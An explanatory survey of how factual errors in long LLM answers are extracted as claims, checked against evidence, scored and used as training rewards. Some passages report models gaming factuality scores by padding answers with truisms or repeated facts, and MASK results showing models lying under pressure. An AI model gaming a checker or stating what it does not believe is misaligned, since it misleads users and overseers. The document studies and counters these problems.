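# Factual error detection in long-form question answering and its use as a training signal for language models

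## What counts as a factual error in a long answer

Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question with a paragraph or more of prose. Large language models, programs trained on very large quantities of text to predict what comes next, do this fluently, but their answers often mix true and false statements. Researchers have built methods for finding the false statements, and they also use the results in training to penalize a model's errors. Detection and training both require deciding what counts as an error, which is harder for a paragraph than for a quiz question with one right answer.

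Suppose somebody asks a model who Alfred Wegener was and gets this (invented) answer:

> Alfred Wegener was a German meteorologist, born in Berlin in 1880. In 1912 he proposed that the continents drift, and he set out the theory in *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, which first appeared in 1920. Most geologists accepted the theory within his lifetime. He died in Greenland in 1930.

A claim is one statement that a reader can judge true or false by itself. The answer makes ten claims: Wegener was German; he was a meteorologist; he was born in Berlin; he was born in 1880; he proposed continental drift in 1912; he set out the theory in that book; the book first appeared in 1920; most geologists accepted the theory while he lived; he died in Greenland; he died in 1930. Eight are true. The other two are false, because the book came out in 1915 and most geologists of Wegener's day rejected the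 theory.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, call such a unit an "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They went below the level of the sentence because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones, as the second sentence about Wegener does. The splitting has no natural end, though. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) splits the statement that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban into one claim per state, and points out that one could keep splitting down to "California exists". Somebody else might count nine or twelve claims about Wegener, and that count is the denominator in most of the scores below.

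A list of claims also omits some statements by design. In instructions printed in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tells its grading model to list real-world facts relevant to the question, each as a self-contained sentence with names in place of pronouns. The model is to skip statements inside a story or poem and list a repeated claim only once.

### False, unsupported and misleading

A factual error is a claim that is false about the world. A checker, meaning an automated system that judges claims, can't observe the world directly, so it has to consult a body of evidence. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim supported if at least one passage in the chosen source backs it beyond debate, and not supported otherwise. A claim can therefore be "not supported" because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't address it. Suppose the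 user had pasted in a short encyclopedia entry that didn't mention Wegener's death. The claim that he died in Greenland would be true but not supported. If the entry misprinted the book's date as 1920, that false date would be supported.

Min and colleagues examined 30 claims drawn at random from those that annotators had marked as not supported by Wikipedia. All came from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. In 13 of the 30, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven, the annotators inferred the error from missing information, such as a film not listed on an actor's page. Five were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia itself, such as a journalist's tribute to a dead actor. Three were annotation mistakes, one was irrelevant to the person, and in one Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. Thirty claims from one system are too few for a general rate,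 but they are reason not to treat "unsupported" as meaning "false". The opinions are a separate problem because no evidence could settle them, so it would not be a factual error if the model had called Wegener the most original scientist of his century.

In its broad and most convenient sense, "hallucination" covers any claim that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for a different definition, based on whether the claim is consistent with the material the model had to work with, regardless of whether it is true. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the text in the prompt, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that answer is a factual error, but it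 is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues draw the distinction because the two problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents made-up content but adds no knowledge, whereas a stale fact calls for newer information. That seems right, but the definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. The answer about Tokyo also misleads its reader, whatever we call the error. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination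 Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, so a hallucination rate means little unless the definition is reported with it.

Some faults involve no false claim. The answer about Wegener, for example, omits the later vindication of continental drift. This is a gap in coverage, the share of a good answer's content that the answer includes, and checking each claim individually would not catch it. Omission can also mislead. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of which facts survive when several models discuss an event, treats a set of true facts as misleading if omission, framing, emphasis or a wrong suggestion of cause would leave a reader with a significantly incorrect understanding. The survey *SoK* (2026) makes the more general point that a claim can be logically sound while the reader infers more from it than the premises support.

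Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers can detect a text that reports accurate events in a false order. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model split each into a sequence of events, shuffled the events, and had the model rewrite them as though they had happened in the new order. The individual events stayed accurate, but the new order implied different causes. In their example, reordering makes a man's violence look like a response to a woman's evening out with someone else. They then measured how well each checker could tell the correct summary from the shuffled one, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore, the claim-by-claim method of Min and colleagues, scored 50.45. The best result, 64.23, came from GPT-4o mini judging each text as a whole.

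A false ordering of events is an ordinary factual error, since "the violence came first" is itself a claim. The fault then lies in the step that discards the ordering before any checking starts. Zheng and colleagues' method, which checks the order of events along with the facts, beat the other claim-level methods by more than eight points. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) reports a similar failure without any deliberate shuffling. When asked about ambiguous names, four open models combined verifiable facts about different people into one paragraph that described no real person. A score that accounted for this mixing was more than 10% lower than FActScore.

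### Truthfulness and honesty

All of this concerns the answer and the world, and leaves the model's own state aside. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long proposal for standards that AI systems should meet, brings in the model's beliefs and defines three properties:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.
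- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful. If a model picked up the date 1920 from a bad web page and gives it whenever anyone asks, the model is honest but mistaken, so its answer is a factual error but not a lie. Another model might give 1915 under neutral questioning but write 1920 because the user pressed for a later date. A checker would mark both answers the same way because they contain the same sentence.

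Telling the cases apart requires a definition of "belief". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from the belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it, and inaccuracy as having a false belief. The study gave models an incentive to say something false, for example when drafting a press statement, and compared their outputs with their neutral answers. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models were answering under pressure, so these results are weak evidence of how often a model lies in a plain encyclopedic reply, but they show that a measure of accuracy cannot substitute for a measure of honesty, or the reverse.

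*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely making something up than repeating a false belief it has learned. Sources differ on how to classify an invention with no belief behind it, such as a made-up date. It is dishonest under the definition in *Truthful AI*, because the system states something it does not believe. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" as a separate outcome and do not count it as a lie. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty, and it is not obvious which category invention belongs in. So a claim that a training method made a model "more honest" needs its terms defined as much as a hallucination rate does.

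*Truthful AI* recommends enforcing truthfulness rather than honesty, because nobody can yet inspect the beliefs of an arbitrary system, and a system could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe convenient falsehoods. The proposed standard is deliberately narrow. It penalises "negligent" falsehoods, which the system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information.

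### Why length matters

If each claim in an answer is true with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, an answer with n claims is free of errors with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98, that is 82% for 10 claims and about 55% for 30. Thirty claims is a realistic number, since ChatGPT's biographies in the study by Min and colleagues averaged 34.7. For 90% of 30-claim answers to be error-free, each claim would need to be true with a probability of about 99.65%.

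The independence assumption seems to be a reasonable approximation, at least for GPT-4o's biographies. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) marked each claim in these biographies as supported or not and measured whether errors cluster. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and indistinguishable from zero between claims further apart. Modelling the claims as a simple chain with that correlation between neighbours raises the 55% only to about 58%.

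Differences between questions probably matter more, and a correlation measured within single answers does not capture them. In Min and colleagues' data, 80% of ChatGPT's claims about well-known people were supported, compared with 16% of its claims about obscure people. If half of all questions are easy, with 99.9% of claims true, and half are harder, with 96.1% true, the average is still 98%, but about 64% of 30-claim answers are free of errors because most of the errors are in the harder half. The 55% is best taken as an illustration of how fast small risks accumulate.

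Length also lowers p itself. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the figure fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%. Min and colleagues had seen the same decline towards the end of answers and suspected, among other causes, that early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by falsifying the first sentence of a biography and letting the model continue. The claims that followed were supported about as often as before (91.2%, against 90.8% with the original opening). They favor the explanation that the model first writes what it knows best and then runs out of facts it knows well. Consistent with this, the share of supported claims dropped more when the model kept to one topic than when it moved between several.

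### Scoring a whole answer

The simplest score is factual precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the total number of claims. If the evidence is good, the answer about Wegener scores 8/10, or 0.8. The score also depends on which answers and claims are counted. ChatGPT's published FActScore of 58.3%, for instance, excludes the 14.2% of prompts it declined to answer but includes irrelevant claims in the denominator. Excluding those claims too, with the same labels, gives about 64.5%.

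Precision doesn't measure how much an answer contains. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one fact and an answer with fifty both have perfect precision if every fact is correct, though the first is far easier to produce. The problem is extreme in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful under its rules, so the test also scores how informative the answers are.

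Precision is usually paired with recall, but nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain. A common substitute is to choose a number K of supported claims that counts as enough. Recall up to K is then min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims, so claims beyond K don't raise it. The harmonic mean of precision P and recall R is F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), set to zero if no claim has support. This measure comes from the paper that introduced SAFE, a checker that looks up each claim with Google Search. With K = 16, three answers about Wegener would score as follows; the full answer is imagined and has twenty true claims, and the one-line answer is "Alfred Wegener was a German meteorologist."

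| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall up to 16 | F1@16 | Major error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Full answer | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| One-line answer | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 | No |

Precision does not distinguish the full answer from the one-line answer. F1@K does, but the choice of K is arbitrary. With K set to 8, the flawed answer has full recall and an F1 of 0.89. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer in each dataset. This kind of recall also doesn't measure coverage properly, because any supported claim counts towards K, so an answer made up of sixteen true claims about Wegener's relatives would get a perfect score.

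Precision and F1@K also weigh every claim alike. A publication date that is five years out counts as much as the claim that geologists embraced continental drift, which gets the story of Wegener's career backwards. The last column therefore gives an answer-level measure, the share of answers that contain at least one major error. OpenAI reports it next to the claim-level rate. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart accompanying the GPT-5 card, o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same share of incorrect claims (12.7% and 12.9%), but 22.0% of o3's answers contained a major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Which model does better depends on the measure, though the gaps are small and the grading model agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers. With between seven and eight claims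 per answer, about 29% of answers would contain an error if errors were independent, so most of the errors must have been minor.

An answer-level rate can also count answers with any factual error, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does. The card warns that its rates are much higher than in normal use because the test conversations are ones that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The rates are not comparable with the GPT-5 figures because the definitions and questions differ.

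### Three ways to train on errors

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on questions paired with target answers, changing the weights slightly to raise the probability of each token in the target. People can write the targets, or the model can generate them. Chen and colleagues, for example, sample ten answers to each question, run a checker over them, and keep the one with the highest precision. This trains the model to imitate the targets, which has a weakness for teaching facts. Training puts no extra emphasis on the tokens in a date, even when the date is the part that matters, and it never includes a wrong date marked as wrong.

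Preference training adds the bad example. Its material is the preference pair, two answers to the same question with one marked as better, say the Wegener answer with the date 1915 and the same answer with 1920. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference. For each answer it takes the ratio r of the probability the model now gives to the probability the reference gives, and it minimises

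loss = −log σ(β log r(better) − β log r(worse)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the gap between the two answers counts, so the loss can fall even while both become less probable. The label also belongs to the whole answer. If the two versions differ in ten places, nothing in the formula singles out the false one.

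In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from prepared ones. A program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. Suppose the reward is factual precision and four answers about Wegener score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting their average, 0.8, gives advantages of +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers it for those in the last, while the middle two have no effect. A limit on how far the probabilities can move keeps each update small. The model then writes new answers with its updated weights, so the comparisons reflect its current errors, whereas a fixed set of DPO pairs becomes outdated. If all four answers score 0.3, every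 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Because the reward is only the checker's score, a checker that accepts 1920 trains the model to write 1920. Similarly, if the answer that scored 1.0 was a single line, training favors that short answer.

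## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

All the scores described so far start from a list of claims. A person can write that list for a short answer, but checking thousands of answers requires a claim extractor, usually a language model given written instructions and a few worked examples. Extraction comes before any search for evidence, so if the extractor distorts or omits a claim, later steps cannot correct the error.

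Suppose a longer answer about Alfred Wegener contains this sentence (again invented):

> He first visited Greenland in 1906 with a Danish expedition, and he died there in 1929 on his fourth and most heroic journey.

It has one factual error, because Wegener died in 1930. Turning it into claims takes four operations:

1. Splitting. The sentence breaks into seven pieces: he visited Greenland; he first visited it in 1906; he made that first visit with a Danish expedition; he died there; he died in 1929; he died on his fourth journey; that journey was his most heroic.
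2. Restoring context. "He died there" gives a search engine nothing to look for, so it becomes "Alfred Wegener died in Greenland". "His fourth journey" becomes "his fourth journey to Greenland", since the number is wrong if it counts every journey he ever made.
3. Dropping what nobody can verify. Whether a journey was heroic is a matter of opinion.
4. Removing duplicates. "Wegener visited Greenland" adds nothing to the claim that he first visited it in 1906.

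Four of the five remaining claims are true, so the factual precision is 0.8. Extractors differ in which of these operations they perform and in what order.

### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

FActScore mostly just splits an answer into atomic facts. In the human study behind it, Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, draft these facts and annotators revise them, but the automated version has no annotators. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that it leaves pronouns as they are, so that a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yields the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." In a biography, "his" nearly always means the subject, but in an answer about several people it can be ambiguous. SAFE, the checker that uses Google Search, keeps FActScore's instructions with small additions, then rewrites each claim to clear up vague references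 and removes irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues found that this removal also discards some claims worth checking.

They also object that both methods extract everything, including opinions, examples and personal anecdotes. Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time, place or relation that a reader needs to identify it. The extractor works on one sentence at a time but also receives the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. It extracts far fewer claims from fiction, as it should, with 0.03 per sentence in short stories compared with 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books.

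VeriScore also doesn't require every claim to be as small as possible. Song and colleagues give the example of the assertion that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting it further would produce the fact that Johnson was impeached and an unconnected remark about impeachment, but would lose the assertion about the precedent.

Three raters compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and chose the one with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of 360 judgments. In their comments, they mentioned trivial claims ("3.2 is a number") and overlapping ones. From one sentence, for example, SAFE had extracted that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

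Claimify, the extractor introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, filters an answer before splitting it into claims. In the selection stage, a model removes content that can't be verified. For example, it cuts only "mind blowing" from a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The disambiguation stage looks for unclear references and ambiguous grammar. A sentence saying that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company did both or only one. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including the parts that were clear. The decomposition stage then splits the remaining text into claims and puts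 any inferred context in brackets, so that readers can tell which words were not in the answer.

The evaluation used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and the extractor from DnDScore, a 2024 method by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze that uses a single instruction to split sentences and add context. To test whether a claim is missing context, a model writes a second version with as much context as possible, and the checker searches for evidence on both versions. The added context counts as necessary if the two verdicts differ. This test is more objective than asking whether a claim looks complete.

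| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source text | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content left out | Verdicts that change with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DnDScore | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |

VeriScore leaves out 44% of verifiable content, so errors there would go unchecked, and its selectiveness looks less attractive here than it did to the raters. DnDScore's extractor captures the most, but about one in nine of its claims is not supported by the answer. Claimify has the best balance between coverage and faithfulness to the answer. However, its own developers ran the comparison, using one set of answers and GPT-4o as both extractor and judge, and they rebuilt DnDScore's extractor from its published description. They checked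 samples of the judge's work by hand and mostly agreed with it.

The last column varies least. With every extractor, more than one verdict in ten changes once the claim has its full context, so better instructions have barely reduced this problem. The paper gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare or AI and reject it, although the original sentence was true. A checker can also accept a claim based on evidence about someone else. "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a page about a John Miller who designs buildings would support it.

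### Keeping the sentence whole

A checker could limit this damage by splitting sentences only when it has to. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) normally checks whole sentences. It discards sentences with nothing to verify, resolves references in the rest, and lists the pairs of entities that each sentence links in a checkable way. These pairs form a graph of entities. If every entity can be reached from every other in at most three links, the checker judges the whole sentence at once. In the Greenland sentence, the places, dates and journeys could all link directly to Wegener, so any two of them would be at most two links apart. The sentence would get a single verdict, and the wrong year would make it negative.

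For a more complex sentence, the checker judges each pair separately, using the full sentence as context. If it refutes any pair, the whole sentence counts as refuted. If some pairs remain unsettled, the system builds a new claim from them and their surrounding context and searches again.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the systems on 2,468 sentences that all of them had judged. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sentences a checker gets right in each category, so guessing between two categories scores 50%. ElementCheck (73.8%) did no better than VeriScore (74.4%) at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones. It scored higher than VeriScore, 57.1% against 51.8%, when the task also required separating refuted sentences from those with too little evidence. This gain is useful because the label "unsupported" covers both. ElementCheck also had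 fewer items to check, with about 18 sentences per answer compared with 34 claims for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE.

The graph itself may contribute little. In a simplified test in which every routing rule sent the same share of sentences for closer checking, the graph beat random selection, sentence length and a count of entities by less than one percentage point. The second search helped far more, raising balanced accuracy from 55% to 70% with the graph switched off.

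Judging whole sentences also gives a sentence with one wrong year the same verdict as a sentence that is wrong throughout. This problem led Min and colleagues to use atomic facts.

### How the split changes the score

With the opinion left out, an extractor could reasonably split the Greenland sentence into two claims, one for each half: Wegener first visited Greenland in 1906 with a Danish expedition, and Wegener died in Greenland in 1929 on his fourth journey there. The first is true and the second is false, so precision is 0.5. The five smaller claims gave 0.8, although both lists are faithful to the sentence and omit nothing.

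| How the extractor splits the sentence | Claims | True | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| One claim for each half | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One claim for each detail | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Each detail, plus three truisms | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Each detail, with the year added to every claim about his death | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

The truisms are that Wegener visited Greenland, that he took part in an expedition and that he died. Such claims are almost never false, so an extractor that produces more of them raises the score of any answer. Adding context carries the opposite risk, as the last row shows. Adding the year to the true claim "Wegener died in Greenland" produces "Wegener died in Greenland in 1929", which is false, so one wrong year now makes three claims false. Precision figures are therefore comparable only if the same extractor produced the claims, and even then an answer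 written in long, dense sentences may split differently from one written in short ones.

Results are mixed on whether splitting an answer into claims helps a checker reach the right verdict. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the instructions from FActScore and from VeriScore. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per input, and VeriScore's produced 8.3. With the same checker, the final verdicts scored 65.5 with FActScore's instructions and 69.8 with VeriScore's, on a 100-point measure that weights supported and unsupported inputs equally. VeriScore's instructions also restore context and drop opinions, so the higher score can't be attributed to the smaller number of claims alone. Magomere and colleagues also trained an extractor with reinforcement learning, partly on whether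 the checker then reached the right verdict. It averaged 8.1 claims and scored 71.8.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, also trained an extractor by reinforcement learning, but rewarded the quality of the list itself. The reward adds up three measures:

- completeness, which is how far the claims together imply the original text;
- correctness, the share of claims that the original text implies;
- "semantic entropy", which measures variety.

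Huang measures variety by grouping overlapping claims and calculating −Σ P log P, where P is the share of claims in each group. Four claims with no overlap score log 4, or about 1.39, and four paraphrases of one claim score zero. All three measures are necessary. An off-the-shelf model with 3 billion parameters had by far the highest variety, but only 11% of its claims followed from the text. Huang's extractor reached 99% on correctness and 94% on completeness.

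Despite that, all seven fact-checking systems that Huang tested did worse on the extractor's claims than on the unsplit originals, losing between 0.1 and 6.6 points of balanced accuracy. When GPT-4 did the splitting, three systems improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Huang attributes the losses to the rule for combining verdicts, which counts a text as supported only if every piece of it is supported. This seems plausible, because if a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 5% of true sentences when they are whole and about 23% when they are split into five pieces. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) accept this risk deliberately in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. Their detector compares an answer with a supplied document and flags the whole answer if the evidence against any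 one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

An extractor can also hide an error by correcting it. If an answer says that Wegener died in 1929, the extractor, itself a language model, may write the correct year, 1930, because it assigns that year a much higher probability. The checker then approves a claim that the answer never made. Huang describes such a case with an actor's date of birth. Oukelmoun and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the extractor to copy claims word for word, but that conflicts with restoring context, which requires changes such as replacing "he" with "Alfred Wegener".

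Good extractors probably seldom correct errors silently. A corrected claim no longer follows from the source text, so it should be among the 1% of Claimify's and VeriScore's claims that failed the test of following from it. But 1% of all claims can be a large share of the errors. If 5% of an answer's claims are false and every unfaithful extraction is a correction, extraction removes a fifth of the errors before checking begins.

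### Filtering out trivial and repeated claims

Truisms are a bigger problem when they come from the model under test than when they come from the extractor, because the model could learn to write them. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on biographies made up of obvious facts, and another on biographies that repeat a few easy facts in different words. The ordinary model had a FActScore of 54%, compared with 83% for the copy trained on obvious facts and 78% for the repetitive one. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82% after training on obvious facts.

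Their remedy, Core, filters the claims between the extractor and the checker. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability that the claim is true given only some truisms about the subject, such as that the person exists or is famous. The weight is about 0.01 when P = 0.99 and about 4.6 when P = 0.01. Core then keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. In the Greenland example, it should drop all three truisms because more specific claims already imply them, which would bring the score back down from 0.88 to 0.80.

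The same weights can also prevent a subtler trick. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could state separately that it landed heads and that it landed tails, and get one of the two claims right. If the extractor also lists the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, Core keeps only that claim, because it is so improbable that it outweighs the other two together, and precision is zero.

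With Core, the score of the model trained on obvious facts fell from 83% to 36% and that of the repetitive model from 78% to 22%, while the ordinary model lost only about four points. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies, then padded the biographies with sentences from the obvious-fact and repetitive models. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but not when Core was used.

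However, Core's filter can lower the scores of answers that weren't written to inflate them. On medical questions, where the base score came from SAFE, the ordinary model's score fell from 83% to 71%. Core also weights claims by how surprising they are rather than how much they matter, so an obscure middle name would outweigh the fact that Wegener was a scientist.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

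The sentences "Geologists rejected Wegener's theory. He left for Greenland and never came back" are each true, but together they suggest that his critics drove him away. In fact, Wegener was leading an expedition and died on the way back from supplying a research camp. An extractor that lists only what the sentences state will miss the false suggestion, so the checker will not test it. Similarly, FActScore could barely distinguish Zheng and colleagues' shuffled summaries from the correct versions.

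If the answer had said that Wegener left *because* geologists rejected his theory, the causal link would be a separate, false claim. An extractor can miss this claim by producing one about the rejection and another about the departure. To guard against this, Magomere and colleagues have the model list relations such as cause, time order and attribution before it splits a sentence. That should help when the link lies within the sentence or close by, since their extractor works with two sentences of context on either side. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking by sentence only partly deals with causal reasoning and with evidence that spans several paragraphs.

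A flat list of claims also doesn't show which claims depend on others. Suppose an answer invents a second book by Wegener and then describes its contents in three sentences. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim. A checker with only the labels "supported" and "not supported" would record four or more errors where the model made one mistake and elaborated on it. It could also label some of the elaboration as supported, if the description matched things Wegener wrote elsewhere.

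Claim extraction also cannot detect omissions, such as the first Wegener answer's failure to mention the vindication of continental drift, because it starts from the text of the answer. To catch this one, a checker would need a separate list of what a good biography of Wegener contains.

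## Checking each claim against outside evidence

An extractor only lists the claims, and finding the false ones takes evidence. Consider "Alfred Wegener died in Greenland in 1929", which is wrong by a year. VeriScore sends the whole claim to Google as a search query and collects up to ten results. From each it keeps the title, the link and a short excerpt, or snippet, but not the full page. A language model acting as the verifier then reads the claim alongside the snippets and gives a verdict. Suppose the search returns these three (invented snippets, but accurate ones):

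1. "Wegener died on the Greenland ice sheet in November 1930."
2. "In 1929 Wegener travelled to Greenland to prepare for his main expedition."
3. "Alfred Wegener, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, fourth edition, 1929."

The first snippet confirms the place and contradicts the year. The second matches the claim's name, place and year but doesn't mention his death, and the third is about a book. A good verifier rejects the claim because of the first snippet, but one that mostly matches words might accept it because of the second.

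Song and colleagues define the possible verdicts by looking at the parts of a claim, here the place and the year:

- Supported: every part has at least one result that backs it and none that contradicts it.
- Contradicted: at least one part has a result against it and none for it.
- Inconclusive: the results don't settle some part, or some results back it while others contradict it.

The definitions of "contradicted" and "inconclusive" can overlap. If the claim also said that Wegener died on his fourth journey, and no snippet gave the number, it would fit both. The overlap doesn't affect the score, because VeriScore counts both as "unsupported". The models that Song and colleagues tried as verifiers also did worse with three labels than with two.

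### Where the evidence comes from

FActScore compares every claim in a biography with the subject's Wikipedia article, which is chosen in advance, instead of searching the open web. Claims can therefore keep pronouns such as "he" without the method looking up the wrong person. Because it uses a saved copy of Wikipedia, the evidence stays the same from one run to the next. However, the subject must have a thorough article. A true claim counts against the answer if the article omits it or if it describes something that happened after the date of the copy.

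SAFE and VeriScore use live Google results, which cover many more topics and include recent events. But the results include pages of any quality, and they change over time, so the same answer can get a different score a month later. Many results don't help check the claim. Song and colleagues' annotators found that the first result supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6% of cases, and the tenth in 13.3%.

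In a grounding test, the evidence is a document supplied with the question, such as a report that the model had to summarise. Oukelmoun and colleagues divide the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, so that a claim can match a single passage or the whole text. A small classifier estimates the probability that each piece implies the claim and the probability that it contradicts the claim. The claim's score is the highest probability of support across all pieces minus the highest probability of contradiction. The claim that Wegener died in 1929 might score 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85 against a document that gives the year as 1930, and 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 against one that doesn't mention his death.

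Some claims cannot be verified from any passage of text. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims whose evidence is in 80 real databases. A verdict can depend on combining millions of records. Reading excerpts does not work at that scale, so a verifier needs to write a program that computes the answer. More than half of the models scored below 55% accuracy.

A fair comparison of these sources would check the same claims against each of them. Magomere and colleagues come close, since they used one verifier with both Wikipedia and Google. When claims were extracted with VeriScore's instructions, balanced accuracy was between 71% and 82% on passages from biographies checked against Wikipedia, and 60% and 52% on two sets of answers checked against Google. But the Google sets required one verdict on a whole answer, which is harder, so we can infer little about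 the sources from the gap.

### SAFE's repeated searches

VeriScore searches once for each claim, using the claim's own words. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a language model choose what to search for and try again. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The model splits each sentence of the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. It decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. Irrelevant claims get their own label and don't count towards the score.
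4. It writes a Google query for the claim and receives the results.
5. It writes another query in light of what it has found so far, and repeats this up to a fixed number of searches.
6. It reasons in writing about all the results together, then labels the claim as supported or not supported.

For the Wegener claim, a first query might return only the page about the 1929 journey. The model could then search directly for the date of his death, which VeriScore can't do because it runs only one search per claim.

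The relevance check is a weak point. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of them gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about castles. Discarding a false claim raises the answer's score.

The procedure also needs many model calls. With five searches, checking a claim takes eight calls: one to rewrite it, one to judge its relevance, five to write queries and one to give the verdict. Song and colleagues report that processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. The fixed instructions for the rewriting and relevance steps alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims.

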